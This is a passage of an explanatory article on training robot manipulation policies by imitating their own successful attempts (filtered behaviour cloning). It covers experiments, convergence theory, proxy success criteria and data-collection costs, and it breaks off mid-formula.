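# Training robots on their own successful attempts

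## What it means for a robot to train on its own successes

Training a robot on its own successes is a way to improve its control software through practice. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from human demonstrations. They have the robot attempt a task repeatedly, discard the failed attempts, and train the model further on the successful ones. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Researchers call this method filtered behaviour cloning, and closely related methods include rejection sampling, self-training and autonomous imitation learning. Most of the robotics work concerns manipulation, in which arms and grippers handle objects.

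### One round of practice

Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, had two robot arms do a grocery-packing task, for example. The arms packed nine items, including a jar, a bottle of mustard and a stuffed yak, into two boxes. Each item has an assigned box, and the task counts as done only when all nine are in the right boxes.

The model that controls the arms is a policy, which maps the robot's observations and a written instruction to actions. The observations here are images from three cameras and the positions of the joints. This policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning that its builders took a pretrained model that reads images and text and trained it to output robot actions. Kshitiz and colleagues had already trained it on about five hours of packing demonstrations, recorded while one person steered the arms by remote control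 and a second person kept disrupting the work, for instance by taking packed items back out. From there the loop has five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task. An attempt is one execution from start to end (papers say "rollout"), and the recorded observations and actions are its trajectory.
2. An operator labels the attempt a success or a failure. In other projects a simulator rule, a sensor or another model does this job; "success judge" covers them all.
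3. The team keeps the successes and drops the failures. Here it took 28 attempts to collect twenty successes.
4. The team fine-tunes the policy on the successes. After each new one it made ten small updates to the weights, and every update drew half its examples from the robot's own successes and half from the old demonstrations, which guard against forgetting.
5. The updated policy attempts the task again.

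One round is a single pass through collecting, selecting and fine-tuning. Each round in this experiment had only one success. Other teams work in larger batches. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes 20 rounds of 20 attempts each, with 500 updates per round and all earlier successes carried forward.

The packing policy succeeded in 12 of 20 test trials before practice and 17 of 20 afterwards. Twenty trials are too few to measure the gain precisely (the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 64% to 95%), but the share of items packed correctly also rose, from 74% to 98%. Kshitiz and colleagues ran the same procedure on a second policy, which had learned from ordinary demonstrations without the disturbances. It needed 82 attempts to produce twenty successes, the same number the first policy trained on, and it succeeded in 4 of 20 test trials both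 before and after practice. The share of items it packed did rise, from 45% to 68%.

### The training objective

Step 4 is ordinary supervised learning. Behaviour cloning means training a policy to raise the probability of the actions recorded in a dataset. Leaving aside some details of how this policy handles time, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, l)\Big].$$

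Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. Training draws a trajectory $\tau$ and its instruction $l$ from $\mathcal{D}$. At each time step $t$, the trajectory contains an observation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the robot took. Suppose, to simplify, that the policy chooses among a few possible grasps and gives the one the robot took a probability of 0.2. That step adds about 1.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the step adds only about 0.7.

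Filtered behaviour cloning uses the same loss and changes only the dataset, which now contains the agent's own attempts minus the failures. There is no term that pushes the policy away from a bad action. Failed trajectories simply never enter the sum. (Many current VLAs, including the one that packs groceries, produce actions by a process called flow matching and minimise a corresponding loss, but the logarithmic form conveys the idea.)

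Some systems use a video model instead of a policy. The model generates a short video of the task going well, and a separate component works out motor commands that would reproduce it. "Generator" is the common word for whichever model, policy or video model, produces the behaviour and is fine-tuned.

### What an executed attempt adds, and what a yes or no leaves out

*VideoAgent* (Soni, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2024), one such video system, shows how a critic's opinion differs from feedback from execution, because it uses both. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model returns a yes or a no on whether the generated video is coherent, respects physics and completes the task. The robot then carries out the plan, and a second yes or no records whether the task got done. Generated videos sometimes show a robot hand passing through an object. The critic may fail to detect this, but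 a real hand will hit the object. The critic's verdict can be no better than its model of weight, friction and grip, whereas execution tests all of these without anyone having to model them.

On a real robot, a person or system must still judge the outcome. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that even an automated grasp check can miss what it does not sense. But judging is now easier, because the judge only has to report what is in a finished scene, without predicting anything.

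The drawback is that the training signal carries very little information. The packing robot issues 60 actions per second and has up to five minutes in a test trial, so a single bit may be the only feedback on 18,000 actions. Filtering gives them all equal credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models, makes this explicit for the equivalent procedure in text, where every token (a word or piece of a word) in a correct answer gets weight one and every token in a wrong answer gets weight zero.

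In one grocery attempt, the robot picked up a jar, dropped it, reached across its body to grab it again with the other gripper, and packed it. If such an attempt ends in success, the policy trains on both the fumble and the recovery. An attempt that places eight items perfectly and drops the ninth is discarded, so the policy learns nothing from it. A failure label also doesn't help much with diagnosis. As Luo and colleagues note, it may not distinguish a gripper that approached at the wrong angle from an object that slipped, though force measurements might.

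Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, observes that choosing successful trajectories selects for both good actions and luck in how the environment responds, but a policy can copy only the actions. If a robot releases a can clumsily and it happens to roll into the right box, the clumsy release goes into the training data. The method therefore depends on averages. Over enough attempts, helpful actions should appear more often among the successes than among all attempts.

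### Why teams do it, and what it costs

This approach is attractive mainly because human demonstrations are expensive. Robot demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the machine through the task. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) puts the labour alone at about $290 per usable hour of data in North America, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions, and gives a quote of about $117 per hour for a full service in China. The North American figure deserves some caution because it is an estimate made with a language model, in a work that proposes a cheaper substitute. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour.

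Demonstrations have problems besides their cost. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOE* that demonstrations often miss situations the robot will later meet, and that operators sometimes act on cues the robot's sensors cannot pick up. The robot's own attempts need no operator, and they start from the situations that its particular policy leads to.

Researchers disagree about whether practice beats further demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, compared the two on LanguageTable, a test bed in which an arm pushes blocks around a table. Adding 10% more robot time as practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. But their method scores each action by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal, so the result supports practice in general more than it supports filtering.

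In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) studied the filter itself on seven simulated and real tasks and found modest gains, on the order of 10%. Collecting a few more human demonstrations usually worked better, even compared with using ten times as much autonomous data. They trained small single-task policies from scratch, while Ghasemipour and colleagues began with a large pretrained model. That difference may explain much of the disagreement, since Ghasemipour and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that pretraining was key to their results.

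Practice also has physical requirements that language models do not face, starting with robot time. If every packing attempt ran to the five-minute limit, the better policy's 28 attempts would take over two hours and the weaker one's 82 attempts nearly seven. Simple tasks go much faster. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), seven arms in a 2018 project called QT-Opt made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours. That task had easy checks and resets built in. Packing has neither, and after each attempt someone must take the items out and lay them on the table again.

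Mirchandani and colleagues had trouble with resets and wear. When their robot practised hanging an oven mitt on a hook, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in a hundred attempts, until they tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. The success rate of an unchanged policy also fell over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt had rested for some hours. They suspect that constant handling was slowly deforming the cloth. Jin and colleagues warn that random exploration can also harm the hardware. Damage such as a broken gripper lasts until someone repairs it, because restoring an earlier version of the software can't undo it.

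### Where the method comes from

Robots learned from the outcomes of their own actions well before this work, and Mirchandani and colleagues compare repeated filtering to reward-weighted regression, a technique from 2007. The current loop owes much to work on language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated this until performance levelled off. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same filter to mathematics under the name rejection sampling, keeping several different correct solutions to a problem.

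*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) used data collected by a robot manipulation policy to train that policy's successor, and *VideoAgent* (2024) applied the idea to a video generator. Later papers trained large vision-language-action models (VLAs) this way. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trained one on its own experience and human corrections, using a method closer to reinforcement learning. *VLAW* (2026) is mainly about practice inside a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe after given actions. Its comparison experiment, filtered behaviour cloning on real attempts, improved the policy over two rounds. Russo treats this family of methods as one technique, "success conditioning", and describes it as learning to act "as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

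### What a practitioner has to settle

Anyone who runs this loop has to decide where new successes will come from, who labels them, and how often to repeat the loop, given how repetition affects the policy.

If a policy never succeeds, the filter has no attempts to keep. Zelikman and colleagues' language model stopped improving for this reason once it could solve no new problems. They gave it the correct answer as a hint, let it reason towards that answer, and then left the hint out of the training data. *CoachSI* (2026) uses a similar approach for robots. When the policy stalls, a vision-language model supplies the next step. Training on the coached successes raised the policy's unassisted success rate in unseen scenes from 47.4% to 59.3%.

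Attempts can be hard to label correctly. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier to detect successful sock folding, using 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled attempts, but it still erred on 10 to 20% of validation cases. One common failure was a sock folded twice, in a Z, which is hard to recognise without depth information. When the classifier labels a failed attempt a success, this false acceptance goes into the training data with the same weight as a real success.

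Repeating the process can improve a policy, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The same team ran two to four rounds on several tasks. Performance kept improving on most of a group of simulated household tasks, levelled off on the real ones, and declined on a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg. Correct labels do not prevent a policy from getting worse. Every practice attempt in the weaker grocery policy's training data had ended with all nine items in the right box, but after training on its twenty successes, the policy knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials. In six of those 12, it went on to pack the gum, which it had not been asked to do.

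## What imitating successes optimises and where it stops

Imitating successes changes a policy in a predictable way, which is easiest to see in an ideal case where the robot has unlimited attempts and the policy can reproduce the successful ones exactly.

### The update in one round

Write $\pi_0$ for the policy that made the attempts. In a state $s$, meaning everything the policy has to go on at that moment, it picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid s)$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance that the attempt succeeds if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with $\pi_0$. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of success from $s$ before the robot has picked an action, which is the average of $Q$ over the actions that $\pi_0$ might pick. Bayes' rule gives the share of successful attempts passing through $s$ in which the robot took action $a$:

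$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Behaviour cloning trains the policy towards exactly this distribution, because its loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the shares in the dataset. One ideal round therefore multiplies the probability of each action by $Q/V$, which raises the probability of actions with a better than average chance of success and lowers the probability of less promising ones. Discarding the failures produces this change without any need to estimate $Q$ or $V$.

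Suppose a robot lifts a bottle, and its only decision is how to grip it. It pinches the cap 50% of the time, grips the side 40% of the time and wraps its fingers round the body 10% of the time. The pinch works in 20% of attempts, the side grip in 50% and the wrap in 80%. In 1,000 attempts, 100 pinches, 200 side grips and 80 wraps succeed, which makes 380 successes. A policy that imitates those 380 successes uses the wrap 21% of the time (80 out of 380), and the success rate rises from 38% to about 48.4%.

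| Rounds completed | Pinch | Side grip | Wrap | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.211 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.543 | 0.348 | 0.572 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.475 | 0.487 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.965 | 0.789 |

The side grip's share of attempts grows for two rounds and then falls, because by then its success rate of 0.5 is below the policy's average. The improvement in that average also shrinks, from 10 points in the first round to 6 in the third.

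In the same example, a scoop from below would work 95% of the time, but the policy never uses it. After one round the scoop's probability is $0 \times 0.95/0.38 = 0$, and it stays at zero in every later round. The success rate approaches 0.8, the rate of the wrap, and never exceeds it. If the policy had used the scoop even once in a thousand attempts, the first ideal round would have multiplied the scoop's probability by 2.5.

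Imitating successes also limits how fast an action's probability can grow. Because $Q$ cannot exceed 1, one round can multiply that probability by at most $1/V$. Where a policy already succeeds 90% of the time, one round can raise even the best action's probability by at most 11%.

### Russo's theorem

Russo proves that this update is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods pick the policy with the largest estimated gain among those close enough to the old one. They need the restriction because the estimate relies on the states that the old policy visits, and a very different policy would visit others. The problem in this case is

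$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)(s)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal I(s).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in state $s$. The weight $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ per attempt under the old policy, and $d^+(s)$ is the expected number per successful attempt. The quantity being maximised is therefore the gain the new policy would make if it kept visiting the same states as the old policy.

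The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved. It is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability, so the same increase in probability counts for more on a rare action than on a common one. Russo gives the example of a policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Moving all the probability onto one of the common actions gives a divergence of about 1, while moving it all onto the rare action gives 49. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, uses a different measure, which becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action entirely.

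The last ingredient is the limit on how far the policy may move. In TRPO an engineer sets it. Here the data set it, through the action-influence $\mathcal I(s)$, which is large when the chance of success at a state depends heavily on which action the policy happens to draw:

$$\mathcal I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of }Q(s,a)}\right)^2,\qquad a\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s).$$

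Russo also shows that three quantities are equal at every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a\mid s)A(s,a)}{V(s)}\;=\;\chi^2\big(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0\big)(s)\;=\;\mathcal I(s).$$

The left term is the relative advantage, which is the proportional rise in the chance of success if the robot draws its next action from the new policy and then goes back to the old one. The middle term is the size of the policy change, and the right term is the action-influence. For the bottle, all three equal 0.274. The success rate rises by 27.4% of its starting value, the chi-squared distance between the old and new grip probabilities is 0.274, and the grips' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.199 around a mean of 0.38, which gives $(0.199/0.38)^2 = 0.274$.

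The ideal update therefore never lowers the success rate, and raises it whenever the policy changes. It can still fail by barely changing the policy. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. One option succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the policy picks each half the time. After one round, it picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the way to the better option's rate. The action-influence is only 0.0001 because the two options succeed almost equally often. A policy that always takes the same action in a state has zero action-influence there, so it cannot learn anything about that state from its successes.

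These gains compound when a task has several decisions. Suppose that after gripping the bottle the robot must place it, and that the three ways of placing it have the same probabilities and success rates as the grips. The whole task succeeds 14.4% of the time before the round ($0.38^2$) and 23.4% afterwards ($0.484^2$), a relative gain of 62%. Adding the two action-influences gives 55%, because the sum uses the old policy's visits and the new policy reaches the placing step more often. Russo's exact formula for the gain weights the action-influence at each state by the new policy's visits and the old chance of success.

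The identity also suggests a way to check a round of training without new robot time or labels. An engineer can estimate the policy change by running the old and new policies on states from held-out successful attempts and comparing their action probabilities. If the policies hardly differ, the round gained little. A large difference is harder to interpret, because a trained network only approximates the ideal policy and can also change in ways that don't help. Russo lists the behaviour of this measure in realistic training as an open question.

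### Repeating the rounds

Russo left open whether repeated rounds reach the best available policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that they do when updates are exact and there are finitely many states and actions. The success rate converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy takes with nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the starting policy has some chance of success from every state. In a state where it has none, the policy's behaviour never improves.

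For a single decision they also bound the number of rounds. Let $D$ be the starting probability of the best action and $E$ the ratio of its success rate to that of the second best. The policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate after $k$ rounds if

$$k\;\ge\;\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon},\;\;\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

For the bottle, $D$ is 0.1 and $E$ is $0.8/0.5=1.6$, so by the formula 15 rounds are enough to bring the success rate within 0.01 of the best. It actually takes 11. Near ties take much longer. In Russo's bandit, the better option takes 110 rounds to reach a probability of 0.9, although choosing the worse one does little harm because the two are almost equally good.

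The guarantee is far weaker for tasks with many decisions. Brun and Sun analyse discounted problems, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes, and show that the number of rounds needed to reach a permitted error $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $(1/\varepsilon)^p$. The exponent $p$ depends on the problem and can be very large. With a discount of 0.9 per step, and a best initial action worth at least 0.5 in every state, their formula gives an exponent of about 98, so halving the permitted error would multiply the bound by $2^{98}$. This is a worst-case upper bound and real problems may behave much better, but it gives a team planning three rounds no guarantee of a small error. Value iteration, a classical method, needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, but it requires computing the values of actions explicitly.

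*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier convergence proof for a method that weights each action by the return that followed. Brun and Sun explain that this method's update is equivalent to theirs. The earlier proof shows that convergence eventually becomes fast, but not after how many rounds. Both proofs assume that the policy can represent the ideal update exactly. Under that assumption, an action the policy uses never drops to zero probability, but in finite batches a rare action can disappear by chance.

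### The link to policy gradients

REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Williams published in 1992. It estimates how the success rate $\rho$ changes with the policy's weights $\theta$, and moves the weights uphill. With a reward $R$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

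Failed attempts contribute nothing because their reward is zero. What remains is a sum over successes of the same term that appears in behaviour cloning. The only difference is that behaviour cloning averages over the successes, where REINFORCE averages over all attempts. Hence, at the moment when the policy is still the one that made the attempts,

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}=\frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho .$$

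One gradient step on fresh successes is thus a REINFORCE step with a different step size. That step changes the policy, so a second step on the same successes moves it towards $\pi_+$, the fixed target that the old attempts define, rather than along the gradient of the current policy's success rate. In the bottle example, unlimited training on the same 380 successes ends at a success rate of 0.484, whereas REINFORCE with fresh attempts would continue towards 0.8. The grocery-packing team made ten updates after each success and mixed in old demonstrations, so it was not running REINFORCE.

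Reinforcement learning can reuse old attempts if it reweights them by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce them. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this is troublesome for long sequences because an attempt's weight is the product of one ratio per action. If the new policy made each of an attempt's 18,000 actions just 0.1% more likely, the weight would be about 65 million. Training on successes without these weights is stable, as Le Roux and colleagues point out, but it keeps the policy near the one that produced the data until someone collects more. Russo considers this a reasonable trade-off when an attempt takes much more resources than a gradient step, as it does on a robot.

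A second derivation reaches the same conclusion from another side. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating filtered data maximises a lower bound on the success rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the steps, which rest on the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ for positive $u$:

$$\rho(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[R(\tau)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big)\right].$$

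Only the $\log\pi(\tau)$ term on the right depends on the new policy, and raising it is behaviour cloning on the successes. The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, and the bound loosens as the policies diverge. For the bottle, one full round raises the bound from 0.38 to 0.430, while the true success rate is 0.484. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by adding importance weights.

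The factor $1/\rho$ matters once a robot practises several tasks. Since $\nabla\rho/\rho$ is the gradient of $\log\rho$, averaging over each task's successes separately raises the logarithm of that task's success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derive this for language models. Suppose a robot attempts an easy task and a hard task 100 times each, and succeeds 80 times on the easy task and 10 times on the hard one. If the team pools all 90 successes, the easy task has eight times as many examples, and the first update follows the gradient of the average success rate. If the team gives each task equal total weight, the update follows the gradient of the average log success rate, which favours the hard task.

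Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, since a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum either way, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the logarithmic version beat standard alternatives in all its tests. None of those tests involved robot tasks, where a single success can take hours to collect. Davis and Recht stress that neither weighting nor any other refinement of the gradient helps with a task that has no successes.

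### Finite data and luck

The guarantee that a round cannot hurt applies to $\pi_+$, and a real team gets only an estimate of it. Twenty successes, as in the grocery experiment, leave most states with no examples at all, and the network has to generalise to them. Changing the weights to fit one situation can then spoil behaviour in another. Russo's exact results do not address this, apart from one bound on the difference between the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and the ideal one:

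$$|\rho(\hat\pi)-\rho(\pi_+)|\le\sqrt{M\Delta/2},\qquad M=\sup_s\frac{d_{\pi_+}(s)}{d^{+}(s)}.$$

$\Delta$ is how far the trained policy's loss on successful attempts exceeds the lowest possible loss, added up over a whole attempt. $M$ is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the new policy will visit a state to how often that state appears in the old policy's successes. The main text of Russo's paper inverts this ratio, but the proof uses the form given here. With $M=1$ and $\Delta=0.02$, the success rate could be off by as much as 10 points, about the entire first-round gain in the bottle example. Keeping the total excess to 0.02 over thousands of actions requires a tiny excess per action, so the bound guarantees little on long tasks.

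$M$ measures luck. It is 1 in text generation, where the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so nothing random happens outside the model. A robot's surroundings can add randomness. For example, a box that a robot tips off a shelf might land upright one time in ten and on its side otherwise, whatever the robot does. If the robot then finishes the task 90% of the time from upright and only 10% from the side, half of all successes come from upright landings. For a policy trained on these successes, the box is on its side in half of the training examples but in 90% of attempts, so $M$ is $0.9/0.5=1.8$.

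More generally, a state's weight among the successes is its normal weight multiplied by $V(s)/\rho$. A dataset of successes therefore covers difficult states most thinly, though these are where the policy most needs practice. This can matter a great deal when there are only a few dozen successes, although it would not matter with exact conditioning, because the proportions of actions within each state would still be right.

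### When the criterion for success is a stand-in

The theory so far assumes that the success label is what the team really wants. Often it is a proxy, such as a sensor reading or a score above some threshold. Russo's result for this case compares the advantage gained by conditioning on the proxy (marked with a tilde) with the advantage gained by conditioning on the true criterion:

$$\frac{A(s,\tilde\pi_+)}{A(s,\pi_+)}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}}\;\times\;\text{Corr}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big(A(s,a),\tilde A(s,a)\big).$$

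The square root is larger when the proxy separates the actions more sharply than the true criterion does, and the correlation is high when the two rank the actions similarly. Selecting attempts by a proxy can therefore raise the true success rate more than selecting them by the true criterion. Suppose the judge accepts only lifts in which the bottle never slips, and that 5% of pinches, 30% of side grips and 70% of wraps pass. One round of imitation then raises the true success rate from 0.38 to 0.563, compared with 0.484 under the true criterion. However, this judge leaves fewer examples to imitate, because only 21.5% of attempts pass.

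A badly chosen proxy does damage even with perfect data. If a sensor checks only that the fingers have closed tightly, and it passes 60% of pinches, 50% of side grips and 40% of wraps, imitating the attempts it passes lowers the success rate from 0.38 to 0.356, even when the labels are accurate about the fingers. Mistakes by a judge meant to apply the true criterion are a separate problem.

Setting a threshold on a score can help or hurt learning. Russo simulates 100 options, of which 99 have an average score of 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1, and one reliably scores about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds single out the reliable option and speed up learning. A threshold that is too high selects the volatile options, because only they score that high, and average performance drops. Scores between 0 and 1 can instead be used faithfully by labelling each attempt a success with probability equal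 to its score. An attempt that packed eight of nine groceries would then count as a success eight times out of nine. This is the right choice if the aim is to pack as many items as possible on average. If only complete orders are useful, requiring all nine items already matches the aim.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which lucky attempts look like skilled ones. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If an agent imitates every attempt that paid exactly 1, a third of its examples are winning gambles, and it averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the losing gambles never enter the dataset. Russo attributes this to the criterion "paid exactly 1", which ignores the size of the losses. A yes-or-no goal has no hidden losses of this kind, and an action that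 works half the time gets half the weight of one that always works. Even so, Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reliably reproduce an outcome only if that outcome does not depend on randomness outside the agent's control, so a policy trained purely on successes will still fail some of the time.

### Relabelled attempts

A well-known objection seems to contradict all these guarantees. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove that imitating past successes can make a policy worse, and that repeating the process can make it worse still. They study methods that relabel each attempt with the outcome it reached, so that every attempt counts as a success at something. For example, if a robot is told to push a block into the left bin but pushes it into the right bin, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach the right bin.

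Eysenbach and colleagues split this procedure into two steps. Relabelling first averages the robot's behaviour across all its instructions, because an example labelled "right bin" may come from an attempt at either bin. It then reweights the actions by how often they led to the outcome. The reweighting is the same improvement as before, but it starts from the average, which may be much worse than what the robot already did when given that instruction. In their illustration, with two tasks and a single decision, averaging loses more than reweighting gains, and rewards fall by about 13%.

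In the block and bins example, suppose a push to either side lands the block in the intended bin 60% of the time and in the other bin 40% of the time. The robot receives each instruction equally often and pushes toward the instructed bin in 90% of attempts, so it succeeds 58% of the time. After relabelling, 60% of the examples for "left bin" are left pushes and 40% are right pushes that landed the block in the left bin. A policy that imitates these examples succeeds 52% of the time, and further rounds don't change that rate. Filtering keeps only the attempts that reached the instructed bin. In 93% of those, the robot pushed toward that bin, so a policy that imitates them succeeds 58.6% of the time.

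The objection therefore applies to training in which the robot pursues several goals and its attempts are reassigned from one goal to another, but not to a robot that practises one goal and discards its failures. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that when data collection always commands the same outcome, the averaging step disappears and exact updates converge to the optimum. A policy with many instructions also avoids the problem in the ideal case if every success stays paired with the instruction that produced it, because the Bayes update then applies to each instruction separately.

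How much relabelling harms the policy depends on the task and on how random the outcomes are. The averaging does no harm when different goals take the robot through different states, and it can help when they call for similar actions. It does the most harm when the robot should act differently in the same states under different instructions. Without randomness, every push would land where the robot aimed it, the relabelled examples for the left bin would all be left pushes, and one round would produce a perfect policy. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the policies learned by such methods change continuously around this deterministic case, so a sufficiently small amount of randomness has a small effect.

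Eysenbach and colleagues also tested a correction that undoes the averaging. The median improvement was only 3% on an existing benchmark of goal-reaching tasks, but it was 149% when they skewed the mix of actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. They suspect the original benchmark was accidentally easy because its data were close to uniform, which data from real robots may not be.

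## Getting enough successful attempts

One round of imitation can only make the policy's existing behaviors more or less likely, so its value depends on the successes used for training. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, collecting $M$ successes takes about $M/p$ attempts, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{M(1-p)}/p$.

For the grocery-packing robot, twenty successes should take 33 attempts (give or take 5) at a 60% success rate and 100 attempts (give or take 20) at 20%. Kshitiz and colleagues needed 28 attempts with the policy that had succeeded in 12 of its 20 initial trials and 82 with the one that had succeeded in 4. Both counts are a little lower than expected but well within chance, and the better policy was also improving as it practised, which reduces the number of attempts needed.

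The formula badly underestimates the number of attempts if $p$ is an average over tasks. The same team ran the loop in simulation with two policies on five long packing tasks that neither had trained on, and collected fifty successes on each task. The policies started with average success rates of 57.6% and 39.2%, so the formula gives about 87 and 128 attempts per task, but they actually took 160 and 3,810.

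The hardest tasks account for the difference. The weaker policy's success rates on the five tasks were 70%, 64%, 56%, 4% and 2%, and applying $M/p$ to each task separately gives an average of about 800 attempts. This is still far too low, probably because the last two rates are based on two successes and one success in fifty trials each. If the three easier tasks took the expected 240 or so attempts, the two hard ones together took nearly 19,000, or about 190 attempts per success. If each attempt ran to the simulation's six-minute limit, 3,810 attempts would take a real robot 381 hours. A team should therefore budget for each task separately and treat a rate based on one or two successes as a guess.

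### Demonstrations that prepare a policy to practise

Both policies started from the same openly released VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, and learned from about six hours of simulated packing demonstrations, but the recording method differed. For the weaker policy, an operator did the task undisturbed. For the stronger one, an adversary kept disturbing the scene while the operator worked, as in the real grocery demonstrations, but here the adversary was a program. The operator was not told to vary the motions, but had to continue from wherever each disturbance left things, without a reset. The recordings therefore contain many examples of the operator recovering and continuing the task.

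For both policies, the team cut the recordings into segments and labelled each with what was achieved in it, such as packing the sugar box into the medium tray. They also fed each policy its last 120 actions (two seconds), because the right move after a failed grasp may differ from the right one on first approach, even if the camera image looks the same. Without this history, the stronger policy's success on the five long tasks fell from 57.6% to 41.6%, while the weaker policy lost only about 4 points.

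Kshitiz and colleagues measure coverage by counting distinct transitions. In simulated packing, a cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays. The box made three distinct transitions between these places in the ordinary demonstrations and seven in the disturbed ones, counting each direction separately. Over all objects, the disturbed data had 85 distinct transitions and the ordinary data had 54, from the same number of hours. The counts were 125 and 72 for real packing, and 19 and 15 for taking LEGO structures apart. Most of the extra transitions in real packing connected places that both datasets already contained. This measure is rather coarse for supporting the team's argument about grasps and motions, because two transfers from the table to the same tray count as one transition however the robot grips the object.

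Making the policy's behaviour more random did not have the same effect as disturbing the demonstrations. The team tested this with posterior behavioural cloning, which widens the range of actions a policy takes where the demonstrations leave the right action uncertain. On twelve unfamiliar packing tasks, it succeeded 64.0% of the time, against 62.7% for ordinary training and 79.2% for training on disturbed demonstrations. Small amounts of disturbed data were worse than ordinary data. With 0.65 hours of disturbed demonstrations, the policy succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the same amount of ordinary data.

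Practice then raised the stronger policy from 57.6% to 73.2% on the five long tasks, and the weaker one from 39.2% to 52.0%. The gains were similar in percentage points, but the weaker policy needed 24 times as many attempts and finished below where the stronger one started.

To see whether each success was also worth more, the team fitted a law to the success rate $p_M$ after $M$ successes, given the initial rate $p_0$:

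$$\log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}=a+b\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+c\log M.$$

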